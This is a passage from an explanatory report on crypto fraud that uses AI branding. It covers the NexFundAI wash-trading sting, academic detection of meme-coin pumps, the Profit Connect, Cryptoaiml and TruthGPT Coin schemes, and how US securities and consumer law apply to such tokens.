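Over several calls in July and August, a CLS Global employee described an algorithm that traded from several wallets so that the activity would look organic. He acknowledged that this was wash trading. The firm's proposal included a picture of a dashboard that showed clients its own volume separately from "external volume", a distinction buyers could not see. CLS Global's traders then bought and sold the NexFundAI token on Uniswap. In a plea agreement, the firm admitted its part in the wash trading. The same office announced the agreement in *Cryptocurrency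 Financial Services Firm Agrees to Plead Guilty to Charges*.

Prosecutors allege that a third firm, ZM Quant, offered to trade ten or twenty times a minute and to use several wallets so that the trading wouldn't look fake.

#### Charges and outcomes

In October 2024 prosecutors in Boston announced charges against eighteen people and companies. They included four market makers (MyTrade, CLS Global, ZM Quant and Gotbit) and the leaders of four crypto companies. The authorities had seized more than $25 million in crypto and shut down bots that were wash trading about 60 coins. The charges against Gotbit concerned Saitama and other clients, not NexFundAI.

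Zhou pleaded guilty that month to conspiracy to commit market manipulation and wire fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts said it was the first guilty plea by a crypto market maker.

CLS Global pleaded guilty in January 2025 and was sentenced in April. *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"* lists the penalty as $428,059 in fines and seized crypto, plus three years' probation, during which the firm must stay out of US crypto markets. The charges against its employee Andrey Zhorzhes were still unproven then.

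Gotbit received a much heavier financial penalty. The firm forfeited about $23 million and had to stop operating, according to the office's June 2025 announcement, *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm “Gotbit” and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation*. Its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, was sentenced to eight months in prison. He had described his wash trading code in a 2019 interview, and the firm carried on for another five years. By the time of the announcement, ZM Quant was the only one of the four market makers whose case had not ended in a guilty plea.

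The authorities have since used the method again. In March 2026 they announced charges in California against ten executives and employees of Gotbit and three other firms, according to the IRS's *Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation* (2026). This time federal agents had created several tokens, according to yyctrader's *Crypto Market Maker CEOs Extradited From Singapore in FBI Wash Trading Sting*. Two of the ten had already pleaded guilty and been sentenced, according to DanvilleSanRamon's *10 crypto firm executives, employees charged over alleged token price manipulation scheme* (2026). On 1 May a judge sentenced one defendant, who had a relatively minor role, to time served and ordered him to return to India, according to Eslinger's *Crypto 'Wash Trading' Co. Employee Ordered To Self-Deport* (2026).

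The NexFundAI operation is good evidence that a token's promoters could easily buy fake trading volume in 2024, but it doesn't show how many promoters of AI-branded tokens did. Zhou showed the agents trading reports for real clients, but the coins' ticker symbols are blacked out in the published charging document.

### How researchers look for pumps

An undercover agent can ask a market maker what it is doing. Researchers have to infer it from prices, volumes and wallets.

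Early academic studies looked at coins on established exchanges. Kamps and Kleinberg (2018) searched for sudden jumps in both price and trading volume. Mongardini and Mei (2025), in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, put the thresholds at a 10% rise in price and a 400% rise in volume. They credit Xu and Livshits (2019) with identifying more than 300 pumps on crypto exchanges. Other researchers studied the Telegram and Discord groups where organisers announced pumps to followers. According to Mongardini and Mei, these studies found that organisers made average returns of 65%, mostly at the expense of outsiders.

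A public announcement lets researchers confirm that a price jump was a planned pump. The organiser of a new meme coin doesn't need a group of followers and has no reason to announce the plan, so later studies have had to rely more on the trades alone.

#### The coins that more than doubled

Mongardini and Mei collected 34,988 meme coins in mid-October 2024. They describe the sample as covering four blockchains (Ethereum, Solana, Base and BNB Smart Chain), but about 2,100 of the coins were on other chains and were not analysed further. After removing invalid addresses and coins with no price, they could follow 20,327 coins for three months. About a third rose in price, a third fell, and the rest didn't trade.

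They then looked for signs of manipulation in the 707 coins that had more than doubled in price. A coin could show several:

| Sign | Coins | Share of the 707 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest wallets hold over 30% of the supply | 359 | 50.8% |
| Wash trading | 282 | 39.9% |
| Small purchases that more than doubled the price | 40 | 5.7% |
| Warning that holders can't sell (honeypot) | 28 | 4.0% |
| Over 30% of the supply given away in airdrops | 24 | 3.4% |
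| Over 30% bought in bundles | 20 | 2.8% |
| Over 30% held in brand-new wallets | 8 | 1.1% |
| At least one of these | 584 | 82.6% |

The paper's figures for the overlaps imply that 311 of these coins, or 44%, showed wash trading or a suspicious price jump. The abstract's claim that 82.6% show "extensive use of artificial growth strategies" is too strong, because that figure includes another 273 coins counted only because of who held the supply or how the token's program worked. A few of those were honeypots, but most just had a few large holders. Such concentrated ownership makes manipulation easier and a crash more likely, but it isn't evidence that anyone manipulated the price.

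#### How good the tests are

To find wash trading, Mongardini and Mei first picked out days when a coin's volume rose more than 500% while its price moved by less than 5%. Real enthusiasm usually moves the price. This gave 3,264 suspicious cases, and they then looked at the individual wallets. They counted a case as wash trading if it passed any of three tests:

- A wallet bought and sold nearly the same amount of the coin that day, within 2%.
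- At least 99% of the day's volume came from wallets that both bought and sold.
- The same wallets appeared on every suspicious day for that coin.

They found 1,014 cases, and a single wallet accounted for about half of them. Three quarters of the cases passed only the test of equal buying and selling. This test can also catch a day trader who buys and changes his mind, or a bot that profits from small price differences, so the true number may be lower. It could also be higher, because the thresholds are high and the method would miss a wash trader who raised the volume gradually.

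A few hundred dollars of trading can make a nearly inactive coin look active. The median volume on a day with detected wash trading was $830, and the median coin was 85 days old when it first happened. One report that Zhou showed the undercover agents listed about $980 to $1,490 of generated volume a day for a client's coin in August 2024.

Mongardini and Mei call the suspicious price jumps "liquidity pool-based price inflation". They looked for tokens whose price had more than doubled within a day, with no more than ten traders and little volume, almost all of it purchases. The median amount spent was $54, and half of the jumps exceeded 500%.

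Their worked example of the method contains a mistake. They say that buying 500 tokens from a pool of 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and 1,000 tokens costs 0.5 ETH and triples the price. The product of the two reserves has to stay at 1,000, so the buyer pays 1 ETH and the price quadruples.

By the same formula, a buyer who spends $54 can raise a price sixfold only if the pool contains about $37 beforehand, so nobody can sell much at the new price. Market capitalisation still rises sixfold, and a price site may show the coin among the day's biggest gainers. Of the 47 coins in the wider sample with a market capitalisation above $1 billion, more than half had less than $1,000 of liquidity. However, two thirds of the jumps involved only one trader, and a person who buys a forgotten coin on a whim leaves the same trace as a manipulator.

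#### From fake growth to exit

The researchers followed the 707 coins for another two months, until mid-March 2025, and found far fewer exits than signs of fake growth. Two coins lost more than 99% of their price in a day and then practically stopped trading, which the researchers count as rug pulls. Another 60 had at least one pump and dump, defined as a rise of more than 50% within a day on a surge in volume, followed by a fall of more than 30% and a collapse in trading. The median rise was 144% and the median fall 56%. A coin that rose and fell by those amounts would end up slightly above its starting price, but someone who bought at the peak would have lost more than half their money.

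Of these 62 coins, 39 (63%) had earlier shown wash trading or a suspicious price jump, compared with about 42% of the other high-return coins. Mongardini and Mei conclude that fake growth often prepares the way for an exit. This is plausible, and the link is real but moderate. Part of it may arise because actively traded coins are more likely to trigger both kinds of test.

A later version of *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* puts the share of high-return coins that are suspicious at 82.89%, consistent with two more coins out of 707. It also estimates that the schemes caused other traders realised losses of over $9.3 million across more than 17,000 addresses. The average is roughly $550 per address, though one person can have several addresses.

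#### Why 82.6% is not the share of all meme coins

The 707 coins were only 3.5% of those the researchers could follow, and they were an unusual group. Manipulation raises prices, so a sample of big winners will contain many manipulated coins. The result is informative about big winners but doesn't give a rate of manipulation for all the coins.

The researchers didn't run the same tests on the other 19,620 coins, so the rate among them could be much lower. Many of those coins had no trading at all. Others may have been fully pumped and dumped before October 2024 and would appear in the data only as cheap coins with a flat price.

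The figure is still useful to someone who picks a coin because it has just doubled, since that buyer is choosing from the group in which the researchers found so many warning signs.

### Teams that do it again and again

A creator can launch a new coin within minutes of abandoning the last one, so Gafarov's *Serial Rug-Pull-Like Exits on Pump.fun* looks at groups of wallets instead of single coins. It searches several periods for sharp collapses in which wallets that bought early were selling, though such a collapse doesn't prove deceit.

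These collapses were much more concentrated in particular groups than they were when Gafarov shuffled the coins' labels within each hour to simulate chance. Most of the collapses involved only a single creator's wallet selling its own coin.

These repeated exits are less clearly profitable. Gafarov added up what each group received from selling its own coins and subtracted what it had spent on them, including the unsuccessful ones. The total was positive in most periods but negative in a few, and those negative results could change sign with the definition of a group, the length of the period or trading costs of about 2%. Counting only a group's successful exits therefore overstates its profits. The data also omit some token transfers and any trading elsewhere, so even totals that include the unsuccessful coins aren't a reliable measure of profit.

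Gafarov also simulated an exit to see what makes one profitable. In the simulation, a creator funds 30 wallets, buys early, trades alongside outsiders for about four minutes and then sells before they do. Over 10,000 runs, the creator gained 29.6 SOL on average, a return of 48%, while the outsiders lost 39.8 SOL. Of the difference, 5.1 SOL went to fees and about the same amount stayed in the pool. The creator made money in every run, but Gafarov assumed that outsiders keep arriving and that the creator sells first.

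A bigger team didn't necessarily do better. Average profit peaked at 33.4 SOL with 20 wallets and fell to 2.2 SOL with 110. Constant trading by the team was costly, and reacting to the arrival of outsiders added little. The result depended mainly on how much attention the coin attracted, and AI news can supply much of that attention for free.

### From a warning sign to an accusation

Anyone who uses tests like these to warn buyers needs to know how often the tests are wrong. Suppose a detector catches 90% of schemes and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary coins. In a market of 10,000 coins with 500 schemes, it would flag 450 schemes and 475 ordinary coins, so just over half of its warnings would be false. That share would be much smaller in a group where schemes are common.

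To measure a detector's real error rates, researchers need coins already known to be fraudulent or not, based on confessions, court findings or careful checks by people. Gafarov has published a sample for people to label, but can't estimate how common fraud is without those labels. Researchers could also test a detector on coins whose market makers have admitted to wash trading, as CLS Global and Gotbit did in their guilty pleas.

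None of these studies reports results for AI-branded coins separately. Mongardini and Mei's data could be used to compare AI coins with dog and cat coins, because "AI" was among the keywords they used to identify meme coins and appeared in about 5% of the names on their initial list. The three months they studied also covered the height of the AI agent craze. However, a search by name would miss coins like GOAT that don't have "AI" in their names.

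## Invented AI traders and AI miners

Operators who claim to own an AI that trades or mines at a profit take payments directly from customers and display whatever balance they choose. Unlike a pump and dump, these schemes don't need a market in which to sell. Some issue a coin, but others offer only an account.

### Why AI suits a Ponzi scheme

A Ponzi scheme pays old investors with new investors' money, so its operator has to explain why returns are steady when markets aren't, and why nobody may see where the returns come from. Claiming to use AI helps with both, because a machine that could predict prices would rarely have a bad month, and its owner would have a good reason to keep the method secret. People who have seen chatbots do things that recently seemed impossible may also find such a machine easier to believe in than an equally skilled human broker.

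Brent Kovar of Las Vegas promoted his company, Profit Connect, in a 2019 video. The SEC's *Complaint* (2021) quotes him as saying that the company's supercomputer "sees what's happening ahead of time" and closes a losing trade early enough to avoid the loss. The company guaranteed customers returns of 20% to 30% a year.

If that were true, the company would have had little need for customers' money. It offered customers up to 30% a year and paid promoters up to 20% for referrals, which is a very expensive way to raise money. It also claimed reserves much larger than all customer deposits combined, and it could have used the machine to trade those instead. Real funds also take outside money, but they usually charge investors fees and pass losses on to them.

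AI mining is even less plausible as a source of guaranteed profits. A bitcoin miner's computer runs a fixed calculation on one number after another until a result falls below a target. Failed attempts give no clue about which number will work, so an AI has no pattern to learn. Software can help decide when to run the machines or how to cool them, but that only lowers costs, and the miner still earns less when bitcoin's price falls.

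### How long the money lasts

A scheme that earns nothing, attracts no new deposits and pays out 2% of the original deposits every month runs out of money after 50 months. If the operator takes a share s of the deposits for himself and his recruiters, the money runs out after (1 − s)/0.02 months.

New deposits can keep the scheme alive for longer, but they also have to cover the operator's share, and they increase the next month's payouts. To stop the cash from running down, total deposits have to grow by 2%/(1 − s) a month:

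| Operator's share | Money lasts without new deposits | Growth in deposits needed to keep going |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 months | 2% a month, or 27% a year |
| 26% | 37 months | 2.7% a month, or 38% a year |
| 50% | 25 months | 4% a month, or 60% a year |

Even at that rate, the cash only holds steady while the amount owed keeps growing. With a 26% share, total deposits double about every 26 months, so the longer the scheme lasts, the larger the losses when it ends.

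The operator is much better off if nobody withdraws money. Profit Connect advertised interest that compounded monthly and an 18-year account for children at 20%. On those terms, $10,000 would grow to about $355,000 on paper, and the company would pay out nothing until the 18 years ended. The SEC alleged that Profit Connect designed its long-term accounts to prolong the fraud.

### Profit Connect

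Profit Connect sold a "seat" on an AI supercomputer that supposedly mined bitcoin and traded shares and currencies. Its owner, Kovar, leased a sales office and a warehouse for a data centre, according to *Owner Of Las Vegas Company Indicted In $24 Million Cryptocurrency Ponzi Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Nevada. One promoter boasted online that the data centre covered 27,600 square feet.

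The bank accounts were much more informative than the building. In the records, which ran from May 2018 to June 2021, the SEC found no revenue. Over 90% of the money came from investors, and none of it went to a broker. The agency alleged that the company spent it as follows:

| Use of investors' money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Promoters | over $3 million |
| Kovar's mother, the company's president | about $2.9 million |
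| Credit card payments | $1.6 million |
| Other people connected with the company | about $1 million |
| Repayments to investors | at least $629,000 |
| A house | at least $440,000 |
| Trading or other investments | nothing |

Some of these categories may overlap. The card payments included more than $23,500 that Kovar allegedly spent at Costco in a single day.

The repayments were about 5% of the $12 million the SEC had traced, while promoters received about 26%. So Profit Connect ran down its money mostly through spending rather than repayments. By March 2021, less than a fifth of what investors had paid in was left, so the company could not have honoured its "money back guarantee" if many investors had asked for refunds at once.

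The deception at Profit Connect also differed from the one at ai16z. People traded the money that an AI was supposed to manage at ai16z, but according to the SEC, nobody traded the money at Profit Connect.

#### What customers could have checked

The company displayed the logos of four financial institutions on its website and told customers that profits went into federally insured accounts there. One promoter claimed the banks had vetted the company "amazingly deeply". According to the SEC, the accounts at two of them never received more than the first $250, and a third could find no account in the company's name. Even if the accounts had held the profits, deposit insurance would have covered only the failure of a bank, not investment losses.

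Kovar's history was public too. In 2010 the SEC obtained a court order against him over a pump and dump, including a bar on serving as a company officer or director. But he introduced himself only as "Brent" in the 2019 video, so viewers had no surname to search for.

Another promoter wrote in April 2021 that the company had passed $1 billion in sales, about 80 times what the SEC found it had raised. It isn't clear whether the promoters knew such claims were false. Some may have believed them, since they were earning good money from the company and it seemed to be paying its bills.

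#### The outcome

In July 2021 the SEC obtained a temporary restraining order and a freeze on the company's assets, according to its *Profit Connect Wealth Services, Inc., Joy I. Kovar, and Brent C. Kovar* (2021). BehindMLM's *Profit Connect Receiver sues 20 Ponzi promoters* reports that Kovar settled with the agency that December. Prosecutors announced his indictment in February 2025, and in August 2026 a jury convicted him of eleven counts of wire fraud, two of mail fraud and two of money laundering.

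By then the known amount taken from investors had doubled to $24 million, according to the prosecutors' announcement of the verdict, reproduced in the FDIC OIG's *Jury Convicts Las Vegas Business Owner of Cryptocurrency Ponzi Scheme*. The money came from at least 400 investors, up from the at least 277 the SEC had counted while the scheme was still running. According to the announcement, Kovar knew the company was unprofitable and had no reserves, and he passed off repayments to investors as income from mining.

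On 30 November a judge sentenced him to 12 years in prison. *Las Vegas Crypto Con Man Gets 12 Years* (McClallen, 2026) reports that the government had asked for nearly 22. According to the prosecutors' sentencing memorandum, quoted in *Las Vegas Man Sentenced to 12 Years* (Las Vegas Focal, 2026), Profit Connect "did not use artificial intelligence" and had mined nothing before the SEC stepped in. The judge said trial witnesses had described cashing in retirement accounts, taking out second mortgages and spending their children's college funds.

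A court-appointed receiver, whose job is to recover money for the victims, has sued 20 promoters who took out more than they put in. Anyone who profited from a Ponzi scheme may have to give the money back years later, even if they didn't help run it.

### Cryptoaiml and the tips that always worked

Inventing an AI trader can take much less work than Profit Connect put into building up a company over several years. On 29 September 2026, the SEC filed a complaint against Cryptoaiml Ltd. and Cryptoaiml Capital Foundation over a platform that allegedly took about $12.5 million from more than 300 Americans between August 2024 and March 2025. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes the allegations in detail. No court had ruled on them, and the article includes no response from the defendants.

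The sellers allegedly recruited customers in WhatsApp groups. In one, called "Citadel AI Community", someone posed as the president of the trading firm Citadel Securities, using biographical details copied from the firm's website. Members received AI-generated trading signals with a claimed accuracy of 98%, and VIP members were told that the firm would bear up to 90% of their risk.

An accuracy figure like 98% is a poor measure of profit because it leaves out the size of the gains and losses. A trader who wins $10 on each of 98 trades and loses $600 on each of the other two is down $220. If every trade instead gained or lost 1%, one trade a day at 98% accuracy would multiply the money about elevenfold in 250 trading days, and anyone who could do this reliably would soon have no need for other people's savings.

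The customers' dashboards showed growing balances, but according to the SEC no trading took place. People who both send the trading tips and control the screen that shows the results can make the tips appear successful as often as they like.

Sellers can also produce a perfect record with real prices. Suppose they tell half of 3,200 people that bitcoin will rise tomorrow and the other half that it will fall, then write again only to the half that got the correct tip. After five rounds, 100 people have seen five correct predictions in a row. The allegations against Cryptoaiml don't involve this old trick, but it is a reason to distrust any short run of correct tips from a stranger.

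#### Paperwork and withdrawals

Within 14 days of incorporating, the entities allegedly filed a notice of a securities offering with the SEC and registered as a money services business with the Treasury's financial crimes unit. The website then described the platform as certified by the SEC, although filing a notice does not confer certification. The notice named an executive, James Peat, who "does not appear to exist". The SEC also alleges that somebody forged the notarisation of his signature.

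Customers who tried to withdraw money allegedly learned that their accounts were frozen and that they would have to pay more to unlock them. This makes the scheme simpler than a Ponzi scheme, because the operator doesn't need new investors' money to pay old ones. The SEC traced about $12.0 million in crypto through four wallets and out of the country, and another $514,000 in ordinary money to entities in the United Arab Emirates and to Chinese companies' US accounts.

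Other regulators' cases suggest that the method is common. In December 2025 the SEC (2025) accused three supposed trading platforms and four investment clubs, one of them called AI Wealth, of taking at least $14 million. The clubs allegedly used AI-generated tips in WhatsApp groups to win people's trust before sending them to the platforms (Infosecurity Magazine, *SEC Charges Crypto Firms in $14m Investment Scam*). The Washington State DFI, the state's financial regulator, alleges that another set of "foundations" used much the same method, inviting people to make test trades and showing them fake profits.

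In all of these cases, the claims about AI mainly gave people a reason to join the chat. The alleged theft came later and would have worked just as well if the tips had been attributed to a human expert.

### TruthGPT Coin

The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General (2023) announced an order in May of that year to stop the sale of TruthGPT Coin, a cryptocurrency. The order was against Horatiu Charlie Caragaceanu and his two organisations, The Shark of Wall Street and Hedge4.ai. Regulators in Texas, Alabama, Montana and Kentucky took part in the same action, according to the Texas announcement reposted by TaxConnections.

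The coin supposedly used a model called "Elon Musk AI" that could predict crypto prices and tell good investments from scams. Its promoters claimed the coin might rise a thousandfold. They allegedly faked Musk's endorsement with manipulated images and animated avatars of him. They also allegedly made it look as if the founders of Binance and Ethereum were involved, along with Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified creator of Bitcoin.

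The record of Caragaceanu's earlier tokens was a better guide to the new token's prospects than any forecast. According to the order, he had promoted one of them as tied to a "money making machine" and said that it, too, could go up a thousandfold. None of the earlier tokens rose much, and all were worth $0 by the time of the order.

He had also told investors they could earn up to 2,000% a year by staking certain tokens. If such rewards come in newly created tokens, as they often do, the promoter can pay them forever, because making tokens costs almost nothing. The 50-month limit on a scheme that pays in dollars then does not apply. But if everybody stakes and receives 2,000%, there are 21 times as many tokens after a year. Unless new buyers bring in more money, each token is worth a twenty-first of what it was, so each investor's holding is worth the same as before.

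New Jersey did not say how many people bought the coin or how much they lost. The website went offline after the order. These were regulators' findings and allegations, not a criminal conviction, and the announcement contains no reply from Caragaceanu. The small amount of visible damage may be a success for the states, if they acted before many people bought the coin.

### The warnings about trading bots

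On 25 January 2024, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the US, published a notice titled "AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines". Orrick's *Securities regulators issue guidance and an RFC on AI trading scams* (2024) describes the notice as aimed at platforms that claim AI-created algorithms can guarantee huge returns. Sikder (2024), in *Investor Warning*, adds that the notice also covered trading signals and crypto arbitrage (profiting from price differences between markets), and used a Ponzi scheme as its example. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, published a warning about AI and investment fraud on the same day.

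A second CFTC notice (2025) warns of a different practice, in which criminals use generative AI to make fake photos, voices, live video chats and trading websites. A scheme can do this without mentioning AI to its victims, whereas Profit Connect promoted an AI that, according to prosecutors, it didn't use. Advice on spotting fake videos would not have helped Kovar's customers, because the man they could watch making the promises really was Kovar.

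The effect of such warnings is hard to measure. Cryptoaiml allegedly started recruiting seven months after the first one, but nobody can count the people who read it and decided not to invest.

### What a real AI trader could show

Automated trading is real and often profitable. Citadel Securities, the firm that Cryptoaiml's sellers allegedly impersonated, relies on it heavily, which is probably why an AI trading group under its name sounded believable. A trading bot isn't necessarily a fraud, but an honest operator can offer much better evidence than a dashboard.

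The most useful protection is an independent custodian, a bank or broker that holds the customer's assets and sends statements directly to the customer. The trader can then place orders but can't take the money out. Crypto exchanges offer something similar when they let a customer give a bot permission to trade but not to withdraw. The bot may still lose everything through bad trades, and a dishonest operator could have it buy worthless coins from the operator at a high price.

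An auditor can also get the balances and trades from the custodian instead of the operator. The records should cover all of the operator's customers over several years, including the bad months, because otherwise the operator could present only the accounts that did well. A steady 2% a month is less believable than an uneven record with the same average, and a bot that made 40% while bitcoin doubled did worse than someone who bought bitcoin and held it.

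A mining company can show its electricity bills, its payments from a mining pool and the addresses that receive its newly mined coins. Outsiders can use the number and type of machines to estimate how much bitcoin they should produce, then compare the estimate with the amount the company received.

A successful withdrawal is much weaker evidence, because Ponzi schemes pay early customers to build trust. Documents from the seller are not enough either, because they can be forged, as the notarisation allegedly was in the Cryptoaiml case. A customer should look up the custodian and the auditor independently and ask them whether they have heard of the company.

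## Which laws apply and what enforcement has done

The SEC could sue Profit Connect because customers gave money to a company that promised to make more of it, which is clearly an investment. A launchpad coin is a harder case. Under US law, much depends on whether the seller is offering a security, a category that includes shares, bonds and a catch-all called the "investment contract". Anyone who sells securities must register the offering with the SEC and publish detailed information about the business, unless an exemption applies. Buyers of securities also have special rights to sue.

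### The Howey test

The definition of an investment contract comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case about the W.J. Howey company. The company sold people parcels of a citrus grove, along with contracts under which it managed the land and shared the profits with them. The Court decided that the land and the contracts together were an investment contract.

The SEC (2026) restated the test for an investment contract in an interpretation that took effect on 23 March. An investment contract exists when a person invests money in a common enterprise and reasonably expects profits from the efforts of others. Those efforts must be "essential managerial efforts" that determine whether the venture succeeds, so clerical work doesn't count.

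| Element | Agent token | AI network token | Pure meme coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment of money | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Common enterprise | Likely if buyers' money funds the agent | Likely if a team sells tokens to build the network | No, because nobody pools the money to build anything |
| Expectation of profit | Usually | Mixed, since some customers buy tokens to spend them | Yes, but only from resale |
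| Efforts of others | Yes, if the developers promised to build or improve the agent | Yes while a team is building it, less so once it runs without one | No, if promoters only hype the coin |

A common enterprise usually means that promoters pool the buyers' money and the buyers gain or lose together. ai16z fits this description well, since its first backers put crypto into a fund. On Pump.fun, the buyers' SOL stays in the bonding curve until sellers take it out, and none of it automatically pays for development. But founders may finance their work by selling their own tokens, and a court could see that as a common enterprise.

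The last two elements depend mostly on what the seller promised. In the SEC's view, buyers can reasonably expect profits if the seller sets out milestones, a timeline, staff and funding, and explains how holders will benefit. A vague promise without a workable plan is probably not enough. The promise has to reach buyers before or during the sale, for example through a white paper or an official social media account, and enthusiasm from fans unconnected to the seller doesn't count.

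Under this approach, Zerebro looks more like an investment contract than GOAT does, because Zerebro has a list of planned products and GOAT's unknown creator promised nothing. The approach also gives sellers a reason to be vague, since those who publish a detailed plan may have to register. A seller who posts "the future of intelligence" probably doesn't have to, and that slogan is also too vague to support a fraud claim.

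Developers who say that their agent needs no people could argue that securities law doesn't apply because buyers weren't relying on anyone's managerial efforts. A lie about autonomy would then help a seller escape the law, which would be a strange result. A judge could avoid it by treating the developers' work on the software as the effort that matters, and most developers do promise to keep improving their agents.

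An AI network token can leave the SEC's jurisdiction as the network matures. The SEC classes a token as a "digital commodity" if its value comes from a working network that no person or group controls. The SEC's 18 examples include Bitcoin and Solana's SOL but not RENDER, FET or TAO. The omission means little, because the SEC chose most of the examples for having regulated futures. The concentrated stakes that Lui and Sun found in Bittensor could matter more if a court decided that a few large holders acting together controlled the network.

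### The SEC's position on meme coins

In its *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* of 27 February 2025, the SEC's corporate finance division compared these coins to collectibles. A meme coin gives its holder no right to income or assets, so it isn't a share or a bond. Applying the *Howey* test for investment contracts, the staff reasoned that promoters don't pool buyers' money to develop anything and that profits come from speculation and market sentiment. In their view, hyping a coin on social media and getting it listed on exchanges would not normally count as managerial effort.

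Sellers of such coins therefore don't have to register with the SEC, and buyers lose the protection of federal securities law. Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025) point out in *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities* that this protection includes the SEC's power to act against fraud. The SEC staff noted that other agencies could still act against fraud. They also excluded products that only use the "meme coin" label to avoid the law, and stressed that their statement had no legal force.

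Hester Peirce, the commissioner who led the SEC's crypto task force, told Axios that the agency's heavy workload was part of the reason for the statement (*Why the SEC staff ruled out actions on meme coins*, 2025). President Trump's family business also had a stake in the question. According to a Senate Banking Committee document about the statement, the Trump coins were reportedly worth a combined $9.5 billion on 20 January, about five weeks earlier.

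Another commissioner, Caroline Crenshaw, objected the day the statement appeared. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Commissioner Crenshaw assails new agency guidance on meme coins* quotes her calling it an "incomplete, unsupported view of the law". She argued that the staff had not clearly defined a meme coin and might have given issuers a loophole, according to Charltons Quantum's *United States SEC Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw Criticises Division of Corporation Finance’s Statement*. Morrison Foerster's *SEC’s Corporation Finance Staff says the offer and sale of “Meme Coins”* (2025) says the statement departs from the SEC's position under its two previous chairmen, who treated most tokens as subject to securities law.

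Her complaint about the definition is fair. The staff described coins that people buy for entertainment and culture, but also acknowledged that speculation drives the price. Agent tokens are especially hard to classify because one coin can have a silly mascot, a working chatbot and a founder who talks about revenue. The staff excluded mislabelled products, but that exclusion helps only if someone is willing to enforce it.

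In March 2026 the Commission itself adopted much the same position. Its interpretation replaces the staff's earlier view and lists meme coins under "digital collectibles". Under this interpretation, a coin that starts as a joke can later become a digital commodity if it gains a use in a working network.

### What changed in 2026

In its March interpretation, the SEC tells sellers how it will enforce the law, but courts must still follow Howey. The most useful part for agent tokens covers how an investment contract ends. A token stops being subject to one when the issuer has kept its promises, or when buyers can no longer reasonably expect it to keep them. A public announcement that the project is over can end the contract. So if ElizaOS was subject to an investment contract, the contract probably ended when Shaw Walters declared the token dead.

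Even after an investment contract ends, buyers and the SEC can still pursue the issuer for false statements it made while the contract existed. But the interpretation leaves room for argument about when a token becomes subject to an investment contract and for how long, which the law firm Davis Polk regards as the most prominent uncertainty. The timing matters for agent tokens because most buyers get them from strangers in a liquidity pool, perhaps months after the developers made their promises.

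The SEC has also proposed a set of exemptions called Regulation Crypto Assets. Jones Day's *SEC Proposes Tailored Offering Regime for Crypto Assets* (2026) explains that, without full registration, a start-up could raise up to $5 million over four years and a larger project up to $75 million in any 12 months. To leave the system, an issuer would file a form certifying that it had finished its promised work or permanently stopped it, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026).

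The SEC proposal, announced on 18 August and open for comment until 20 October, would override state registration requirements for these offerings. Covington's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) notes that it would leave other state laws and the federal bans on fraud and manipulation in place. Sellers of pure meme coins would gain nothing from an exemption because they already don't have to register. The likely users are agent and network projects with a real plan.

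Congress has not settled which laws apply. On 15 September the Senate failed to advance the Clarity Act, a broad crypto bill, after Democrats and a few Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

### Fraud law without securities

Federal prosecutors can charge a token seller with wire fraud whether or not the token is a security. Wire fraud is a deliberate scheme to get money or property through material lies, using electronic communications, and each count carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to show that a particular buyer relied on the lie, but they must prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. That is difficult if a founder can plausibly claim that he expected to finish the product.

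The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices without proving intent. It has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decision. A false claim such as "Our agent trades without human help" could meet this test even if the founder believed it. Buyers can't sue under the FTC Act, and since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling the agency has had to use slower methods than its usual one to recover their money.

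The CFTC can pursue fraud and manipulation in sales of commodities. When it joined the SEC's March 2026 release, it said that non-security tokens could count as commodities. It used its powers against Mirror Trading International, whose founder claimed to run a trading program. But it has no general power to require people to register before they sell a coin for immediate delivery. Most of these laws therefore help buyers only after the sale, when their money may already be gone.

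### Why the Zerebro buyers used consumer law

Jonathan Beckwith's lawsuit over Zerebro begins with counts under sections 349 and 350 of New York's General Business Law, which ban deceptive practices and false advertising. The other four counts are negligent misrepresentation, fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. He made no claim under federal securities law.

One likely reason is that Beckwith avoids having to prove ZEREBRO was a security, a year after the SEC's staff said most meme coins weren't. Timing may also have mattered, because a buyer who claims that somebody sold an unregistered security generally has one year from the violation to sue, and the token had launched more than 15 months before Beckwith filed in February 2026. A securities fraud claim would have required detailed facts pointing to the founders' intent before his lawyers could demand any internal documents.

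The New York statutes require much less. A plaintiff has to prove that the conduct was aimed at consumers, that it would mislead a reasonable consumer in an important way, and that the plaintiff suffered a loss because of it. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove intent or reliance on the statement. An ordinary fraud claim in New York requires proof of both, by clear and convincing evidence.

The statutes also set minimum damages of $50 per person under section 349 and $500 under section 350. If 1,000 buyers lost $40 each, they would have lost $40,000 in total, but the minimum damages under section 350 would be $500,000. New York's courts don't normally allow class actions for these minimum sums, but federal courts do under a 2010 Supreme Court decision, which makes a federal court in New York an attractive place to sue.

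#### Where the claim could fail

Defendants can argue that a token people buy for profit isn't a consumer product. Many courts have refused to apply section 349 to securities, and Beckwith's *Complaint for Damages* makes this argument harder for him to answer. It calls ZEREBRO a "meme-token scheme" but also accuses Agustín Cortes of making "promises that the token would appreciate based on Defendants' execution", which closely resembles the Howey test for a security. The founders might argue that their token was a security so that consumer law wouldn't apply.

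The deception also has to affect a consumer in New York. Beckwith is Canadian, and his complaint's best link to the state is probably an unnamed New York resident who lost $10,435.41. Its other links are weaker. For example, he notes that Solana Labs has engineers in New York City, which is little evidence of where anybody deceived a buyer.

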